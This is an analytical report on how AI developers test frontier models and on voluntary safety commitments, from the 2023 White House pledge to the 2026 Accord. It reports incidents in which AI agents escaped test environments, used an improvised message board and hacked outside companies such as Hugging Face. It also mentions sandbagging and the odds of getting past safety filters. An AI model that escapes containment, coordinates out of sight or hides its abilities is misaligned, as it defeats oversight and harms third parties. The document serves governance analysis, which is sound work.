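Google's plan also relies on the developer's own measurements, but the developer would have to sign a statement about them before releasing a significantly more capable model. A regulator can later show that a signed statement is false. Meta's essay has nothing on external audits and little on reporting, although the following month Meta joined an accord calling for independent audits.

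The essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, according to Fortune (2026). The timing was awkward because the proposal asks the public to trust developers. The hack happened during pre-deployment testing, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent it. The episode supports Zuckerberg's case for involving the government earlier but weakens his case for leaving the final decision to Meta.

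### From choosing a risk to reporting the result

Developers' testing procedures differ in detail but follow roughly the same order. Cyberattacks are the easiest risk to trace through the steps because several companies' tests for them produced striking results in 2026.

The developer begins by choosing which risks to track. If it leaves a risk out, it sets no threshold for that risk and may never test for it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that nine of twelve companies monitored between two and four kinds of risk. The most common were cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under their published criteria, OpenAI and Meta track a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either instantaneous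 or impossible to remedy. Cohere, a smaller developer, leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them too immature.

The developer next sets thresholds. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, Meta describes one as an automated end-to-end attack on a company-sized network that has all its security updates and uses multi-factor authentication. This is more useful than a threshold such as "severe cyber risk", because testers can build such a network and see whether the model gets in. Ideally the company also states how strong its safeguards must be once a model reaches the threshold, and explains why the remaining risk would be acceptable.

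Before they can trust a low score, testers have to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. They switch off the safeguards, connect the model to the tools that an attacker would have, and give it plenty of time and many attempts. The number of attempts can change the answer completely. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in only 2% of its tries. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent tries is

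1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A tester who runs the model five times will probably record no successful attacks, but an attacker who runs it a hundred times will probably succeed. Some models may also hide their abilities during tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging, which OpenAI lists among the risks it tracks.

The developer then runs the tests. OpenAI used ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working exploits without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. At that price, the hundred attempts in the example above would cost less than $5,000.

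When a model scores high on ability, staff and invited outsiders red-team its safeguards. If a filter like Fable 5's new classifier stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That figure is too high for casual misuse, because real attempts are rarely independent and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying. It may be too low for an attacker who learns from each failure. The tests also cover only the attacks that someone has thought of, and Amazon's researchers, not Anthropic's, found the hole in Fable 5's original safeguards.

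After testing a model, the company decides whether to release it. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public, though no federal licensing law required it to. Anthropic had measured a dangerous ability, recognised it and given up some revenue because of it, which is the best evidence that testing by developers can work. But its results were relatively clear. A company whose model scored just above a threshold could more easily persuade itself to release it.

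Finally, the developer reports its findings, usually in a system card. The report gives outsiders their first chance to check the developer's reasoning, but a company can skip this step. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, which is the same kind of document, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

### Scoring the written plans

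Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the French non-profit SaferAI, studied what companies commit to in their published safety frameworks. They based 65 weighted criteria on a model of risk management drawn from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. One criterion is whether the company has set out the maximum risk it will accept, at least in words. The researchers scored all twelve frameworks on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A statement that a company "may consider" doing something scored lower than a promise to do it.

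The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them with safeguards and 49% for governance. Its average of 34% was the highest overall score. OpenAI followed with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

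These numbers sound dreadful partly because of the benchmark. The researchers call it aspirational, since nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their procedures. To find out what was already feasible for AI companies, they combined the best scores any company had earned on each criterion. A company that adopted all these existing practices would get 54%.

| Group of criteria | Median company | All best existing practices combined | Gap (percentage points) |
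|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

The 54% may be slightly generous, because it takes the highest of twelve scores on every criterion and so picks up any lenient ones. In the table, even the best existing practices score only 39% for analysing risk, where the science is young and a developer's expertise should help most. The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who may challenge them and who checks afterwards. Companies can copy governance arrangements from banks and airlines without new research, but seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most documented no executive with specific responsibility for risk.

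Companies also scored low on committing to look for kinds of risk not yet on their lists, with none above 10%. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

The researchers scored only the wording of the frameworks, so a careless company with a well-written framework could outscore a more careful one. They also couldn't tell whether a promised process was effective, and a company could earn points for a precise threshold even if it was set far too high. The scores involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

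### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades a broader range of behaviour. For its Summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June from published documents, test results and a survey that five of them answered. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, using their own weightings of the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

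Anthropic came first with a C+. The table sets the grades most relevant to testing beside the earlier framework scores.

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | No framework |
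| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | No framework |
| xAI | F | D- | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No framework |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No framework |

Under risk assessment, the experts considered tests that companies had run on their current leading models, rather than promises to test. This helps explain why Google DeepMind, which had more testing to show, did much better than Meta there, even though Meta, which had written firmer promises, scored a point higher with Stelling and colleagues. Both kinds of information are useful for deciding which company to trust, but the record of testing seems the better guide to what a company will do next.

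The experts criticised even the leading companies for setting thresholds that nobody could measure and for leaving it unclear who could stop a release. The institute recommended that OpenAI's leadership give up its power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. The experts couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release. They also objected that several companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause.

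Some features of the index reflect the institute's own views. Fortune reported that Anthony Aguirre, who leads the institute, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling for governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence under present conditions, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could lose marks on both however carefully it tested its models. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether a C came from seven experts who agreed or from some who gave As and others who gave Fs.

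The index measured how much testing OpenAI did, but it had little evidence about whether the company could run the tests safely. This more basic limit became obvious within weeks. OpenAI led the risk-assessment area because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers, yet agents broke out of one of its tests that summer. The institute did give OpenAI good advice, which was to assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so broadly, but this advice was only published in July.

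### Conflicts of interest

A developer that tests its own model usually wants a particular result, and it doesn't have to falsify anything to get it. Suppose the model that scored 62 against a threshold of 60 has a true level of 62, but its results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3. A single run will come out below 60 about 25% of the time. If the company runs the test three times and can find a reason to prefer the lowest result, its chance of having a score below 60 to report rises to about 58%. Each result would be real, and the company might give its reason in good faith, since test software does break and prompts can be badly written.

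A company could easily remedy this by deciding in advance how many runs to do and how to combine them. But outsiders cannot tell whether it has followed that rule unless it publishes the rule before testing and discloses every run.

Choosing the threshold gives the company even more freedom. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose cybersecurity test results exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published the final framework without them. This doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, and a company may have good reasons to revise a draft. But no one outside xAI could make it explain the change, and a threshold provides little protection if the company can remove it after a model exceeds it.

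Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. A developer can then argue that its model adds little danger because a similar one is already on the market. That may be true of each release on its own, but if every company reasons this way, the accepted level of risk can keep rising without anyone having decided that the higher level is safe.

Outsiders sometimes dispute a company's judgment about whether its models have reached its own thresholds. After the Hugging Face breach, AI safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported. They could argue this because the evidence had gotten outside the company. When a test stays inside the company, critics have only the results it publishes.

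Developers also give new models to their own engineers and researchers, often long before release, and a model used inside a company can have access to source code, passwords and other models. Tests finished by launch day may therefore come months after the model could first have done damage. Stelling and colleagues note that California's S.B. 53 requires frameworks to cover internal deployments. A developer that regulates itself can choose whether to cover them, and testing before internal use would make its own staff wait.

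### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. The case for developer testing relies on developers' access, knowledge and speed. OpenAI had all three but, mostly because of how it handled warnings, it let the evaluation continue until its agents had attacked real companies.

About a month before the first serious alert, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Sabin's account of these events comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, in which the company conceded, "with the benefit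 of hindsight", that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Companies have reason to decide before a test which events will end it, because warnings are harder to recognize at the time than in hindsight. Agents in security tests are supposed to behave like intruders, and on-call staff presumably get many alerts that mean nothing. An agent reaching the internet without permission would be an obvious event to include. Otherwise, whoever is on duty has to decide whether an alert that may be false justifies interrupting expensive work.

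Two employees had raised the problem with senior management months earlier. The New York Times saw their emails and reported on them in September, in an article that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company then added no security protocols.

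The emails are good evidence of the warning and the reply, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the accounts of the two anonymous employees. Better monitoring also might not have prevented the breach. Still, it is significant that the executives reportedly cited the release date rather than saying the monitoring was adequate.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, reports OpenAI's response. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every security report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts at once when outside researchers report vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some AI development. But independent researchers had told the Times that OpenAI at first disregarded the vulnerabilities they found. The two employees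 had been able to raise their concerns with top executives, and their complaint was about how the executives responded.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that employees had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and had taken them to top leaders and the board of directors. Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. If that account is right, the warnings reached people with the authority to act, and another reporting channel would have made little difference.

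After the breach, OpenAI paused some model work, delayed the release of its Astra model and published a lot of embarrassing detail about its own failures, including the rewards that had encouraged the behaviour. Few outsiders could have produced such an account. But most of this came after Hugging Face had been harmed, when state officials were also investigating OpenAI, and lawsuits followed. So it is hard to know how much the company would have disclosed if its agents had broken into only its own systems.

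Other testers have had similar trouble. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and models acted without authorisation in the UK AI Security Institute's tests that July. So moving the tests to a public authority would not have guaranteed that the agents stayed contained. But an authority would have had the advantage of having no release deadline to meet. A company could get part of that advantage by giving someone not bound by the product schedule the power to stop a test, and by barring executives from overruling that person.

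Such a person would still be an employee. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", after they accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety (Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026)). OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about how they behaved, but it was also the company they had accused, and the next employee who thinks a test should stop will know that they were fired.

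## Voluntary commitments and company compliance

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have made many public promises about how they will test their own models, usually at a government's request. Some promises commit a company to a specific act, while others only state a good intention. The announcements rarely make the difference clear, because governments and companies tend to call all of them commitments.

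### Three tests

Three questions help distinguish a commitment from a statement of intent. Is the promise specific enough that two people with the same facts would agree on whether the company kept it? Can outsiders get those facts? Does the company lose anything if it breaks the promise?

A company that promises to take safety seriously could do almost anything and still claim to have kept its promise. A promise to hire an outside auditor by 31 December is specific enough to avoid this problem, but even an exact promise may be impossible to check. If a company promised that only forty named employees could access its model weights, nobody outside would notice if the number gradually rose to two hundred.

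A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may face a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract or bad press. These consequences arise only if someone discovers the breach, and they deter it only if the expected cost exceeds the gain. Suppose that releasing a model six weeks early, against a promise, is worth $200 million to a developer, and that exposure would cost it $1 billion. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected cost is $100 million and the breach pays. At 30%, the expected cost is $300 million and it doesn't. A pledge without a formal penalty can therefore have some force if breaches are easy to detect, but even a heavy penalty adds little when nobody can check whether the company has kept its word.

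### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple the following July. There were eight promises, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out in detail. In brief, the companies would:

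1. red-team their models, using both staff and outsiders, for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control;
2. share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with governments and one another;
3. protect proprietary and unreleased model weights, including from their own employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
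5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, and empower their trust and safety teams;
8. use AI on society's greatest challenges, and help students, workers and citizens to adapt to it.

Some of these promises are specific enough to check, such as paying bounties for flaws in a company's AI systems. But the seventh commitment includes "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", and the White House's three-page document contains no criteria for meeting either.

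The July version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company some way behind the leaders could have signed it and released several models that it didn't cover. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so that each company's next flagship would be covered.

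The pledge does badly on the second and third tests. Only the sixth commitment required the companies to publish anything about their conduct. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. The companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments have outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which has been rescinded.

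### Scoring the sixteen signatories

To find out how many of their promises the companies had kept, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They applied these to all sixteen companies, making 480 decisions in total. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

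The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had the least time, having signed less than six months before the cut-off.

The average conceals large differences between promises. This selection of indicators shows how far they ran.

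| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities | 16 |
| Join or set up a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which a model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
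| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on commitments that were also good marketing or took little effort. Every company describes what its models can do, because that's how it sells them. All sixteen got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

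The scoring also happened to produce some evidence on the first test. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately before comparing notes, and they agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. Two people awarding points at random, each at about the final rate of 53%, would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues identify the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core source of the disagreement. If two careful readers with the same documents disagree on about a quarter of the cases, a company accused of breaking its promise can usually offer another reading of it.

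### Securing model weights

The third commitment, on protecting model weights, had the worst result. A thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself and can remove its safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave one point each for cybersecurity practices around the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and restricting access to the employees who need it.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each got two points. OpenAI and Microsoft both described a secure research environment and a system for controlling access, but neither documented an insider-threat programme. Anthropic was the only company to mention one. Amazon and Google must have had one point each, since they were the only others above zero. The remaining eleven companies scored nothing: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Together, the 16 companies scored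 eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

Eleven companies scored zero, which means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that they guarded their models. A company has good reasons not to publish the details of its security, so a zero doesn't show that it left its models unguarded. Some of the eleven also had little to guard. Wang and colleagues point out that several signatories largely don't develop models, and argue that the White House should have written different promises for them. Meta was giving away the weights of its flagship Llama models at the time, so for Meta the promise mattered mainly before a release.

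How much a zero reveals depends on how likely a company that kept the promise would have been to publicise it. Suppose that 60% of companies have an insider-threat programme, but that only one in ten of those would describe it in public. Among companies that score zero, the share that have a programme is then

(0.60 × 0.90) ÷ (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40) = 0.54 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 57%.

The zero lowers the estimate only from 60% to 57%. But a bug bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports, so perhaps 95% of companies that offer one would announce it. A zero would then lower the estimate that a company has a bounty from 60% to about 7%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that people have focused on the wrong result. The average for the fourth commitment, on rewarding outside reports, was 34%, twice the figure for weight security, and eight companies scored zero. Because a company with a bounty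 has good reason to advertise it, those zeros are much stronger evidence of a broken promise than zeros for weight security.

The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average across all companies falls from 53% to about 47%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something else that undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its messaging services prevents the detection of some abuse.

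A high score is also weak evidence of how well a company handles dangers that the White House did not anticipate in 2023. None of the 30 indicators covered keeping a model contained during a test. OpenAI scored highest, and a year and a half later its agents escaped containment during a test.

### Did the pledge change anything?

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories of the 2023 pledge once, at the end of 2024. Their scores don't show whether the pledge changed conduct, because the companies might have behaved the same way without it. To show a change, the researchers would have needed data on the companies' conduct before July 2023, and ideally on similar companies that never signed, but they had neither.

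Wang and colleagues' results have more than one possible explanation. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, and those who joined in September 45%. Forum membership may have helped, since the forum publishes technical reports on meeting such commitments. But its members were also the richest and most closely watched developers, with large safety teams. The White House probably approached the first seven companies because they were already doing much of what it wanted. Wang and colleagues similarly think the gap between the July and September groups probably reflects business practices that differed from the start.

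A year after the first seven companies made their pledges, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked them for MIT Technology Review what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as showing evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on sharing information, outside reporting and public reporting. Companies may well have done more red-teaming in 2024 than in 2022, but by then they also had more capable models and many more customers asking about safety, so an increase would not show that the pledges caused it.

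Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, stating what they did for each promise and what they would have done anyway. The second part relies heavily on companies' honesty. It would be easier to record what each company is already doing on the day it signs, so that anyone could compare that with what it does later.

### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

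At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. The White House pledge had not required a document by a set date. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

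The first part, publishing a framework, takes a few minutes to check on the company's website. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored came from ten of the original sixteen companies plus Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. METR still counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

| When the framework appeared | Original Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
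| Before the company signed | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| After signing and by about the time of the Paris summit | Naver (2024); Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft (early 2025) |
| Draft by the summit, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| None among the twelve | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

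Nine of the sixteen companies had safety frameworks on time, one had a draft, and six are missing from the list. Mistral, a French company, had no framework even though France was hosting the summit. Some of the six may have published policies that addressed some of the same issues but didn't count as a safety framework. A few had stopped competing at the frontier, which makes their omission less serious. The commitments set no penalty for failing to produce a framework.

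The publication dates of the safety frameworks are better evidence than Wang and colleagues' scores that a pledge can change what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before they signed, so the pledge didn't lead to those. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs, and xAI published a draft, within a few weeks of one another and close to the deadline. It's hard to think of a reason other than the pledge for six companies in three countries to publish at the same time.

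Stelling and colleagues scored all six of these frameworks below 25%, and some of the twelve that METR examined lacked the conditions for halting release or development that companies had promised in Seoul. Companies largely kept the promise to publish a framework by a set date, but a thin framework was enough to do so, and the companies themselves decided what counted as an intolerable risk.

### The White House Accord of 2026

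Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about the White House Accord at a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing, according to a source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gathers reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner and later drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting on 29 September but didn't sign, although both had made the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

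The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fills one page, with a second for signatures. Its name follows President Trump's order, issued the same day, that federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives the fullest account of the accord's terms, under which each company should have four layers of controls and audits.

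The innermost layer consists of controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into technical systems. The next layer is an internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone else and oversees the fixes.

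The clause about hacking clearly came from recent incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. OpenAI's July breach is a reasonable test of the design. The company already had a version of the first layer in its monitoring tool, but the response to the alert failed. A separate team responsible for ensuring that alerts led to repairs might have stopped the breach, particularly if that team didn't answer to the people who wanted the model out on time. The board committee looks less promising because, according to Reuters, employees had taken security worries to OpenAI's board for years.

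The Accord is narrower than the 2023 pledge. It omits watermarks, bounties, information sharing with government and model weight security. Its auditors report to the board committee and have no duty to publish their findings. The four layers are supposed to give customers and the public confidence, but people outside the company would have to take its word that the auditor was satisfied.

### "Believe" and "should"

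The sharpest criticism of the text came from Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. US law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, which is close to the three tests used here. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin objects to the sentence in which the signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. Martin argues that a government lawyer would strike both words at once because no conduct could prove such a statement false. For example, a company that never hired an auditor could still believe that it should.

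The companies do promise that they "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices. Even this promise may have had some effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government earlier that month to waive antitrust rules so that competitors could work together on safety. Martin thinks that Trump's signature could plausibly be read as a hint that the authorities would not enforce those rules against such cooperation, though it isn't a legal waiver.

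Martin's complaint about the verbs is fair but slightly overstated. The Accord ends with the statement that, whether or not the law comes to require the controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a promise by any ordinary reading. But the controls must be "robust", and without a standard for robustness, an outsider couldn't show that a company had fallen short, however firmly the commitment was worded.

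Other critics were more concerned about the lack of enforcement than about the wording. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Amodei, who had just signed, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

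One argument for the Accord is that there were few alternatives. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that consensus was elusive. A detailed statute might go out of date just as fast, whereas six companies can revise a one-page pledge at their next meeting. Wang and colleagues, who have criticisms of voluntary measures, grant that such measures let companies try different methods and aim at something other than the lowest legal risk. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, while listing questions that it leaves unanswered. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

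This defence has the merit of being testable. More precise terms should follow if the Accord is a first step, but not if it was mainly a photo opportunity.

### Implementation since September

Some more precise terms followed. Trump had told reporters that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise, and on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to be headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

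On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it had absorbed. They agreed on dates, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, and the table shows them beside their layers.

| Layer | What the companies agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
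| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a test or a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must be finished, and who sees it |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

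These promises are much better than the September ones. In the new year, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and any company without one will have missed a date it agreed to. The wording is also firmer in places. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to minimum standards but only "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

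The deadlines in the table cover setting up the arrangements but not using them. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, give it no access until summer, and still meet every deadline. The deal also leaves the choice of auditor open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on auditors, but the question is still a good one.

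As of early December, none of the deadlines has arrived, so compliance cannot yet be measured. But the administration went back to the companies within ten weeks and obtained dates from them. This follow-up had no equivalent under the 2023 commitments, and it lends some support to those who called the Accord a beginning.

The consequences of a breach are harder to judge. The pledges remain voluntary, and the task force has announced no penalty. But the companies have seen the Commerce Department take Fable 5 off the market with a letter, and they may be reluctant to test officials' warning about what "will not be tolerated". The trade commission's place on the task force could also matter, since it acts against companies that deceive the public. It would be easier for the commission to act against a company that announced an independent audit and never had one than against a company that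 had merely failed to be "robust". Nobody in the administration has said that the commission would bring such a case. For now, the consequences of breaking the Accord depend on how a few officials choose to respond, so a company may fear punishment with little idea of how to avoid it.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest set of AI principles may not amount to a pledge. King Charles gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and after two more months of confidential discussions the Ditchley Foundation published ten principles on 4 December. They describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and call for "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarises one of the main themes as the view that people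 should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions.

It isn't clear which companies promised to follow the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relays a BBC report that calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's own announcement says only that people from these companies and Amazon were among the contributors. A company accused of imprudence could reasonably point out that contributing to the principles is different from promising to follow them.

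It is also hard to imagine accusing a company of breaking the principles. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April and released Fable 5 in June, and a reasonable person could call both decisions prudent, or only one. The principles set no date, provide for no one to check on the companies and attach no consequence to ignoring them.

The foundation presents the principles as values and limits against which people might judge their choices. They can still help, for instance, an employee who wants to argue against a release and needs something to cite. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them on the understanding that engineers would have to put them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by testing and monitoring the system as it changes. A company could promise to do these things by a set date, and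 someone else could check whether it had.

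## Safety promises under competition

A developer can make a safety promise sincerely and still break it later. Keeping the promise may cost months of revenue, and if rivals carry on regardless, the public may be hardly any safer. Game theorists model this kind of situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

### A game with two companies

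Suppose two equally strong companies each have a new model almost ready. Each can be careful and finish its safeguards before release, or rush and release the model without finishing them. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the company's own payoff first and its rival's second.

| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The company rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

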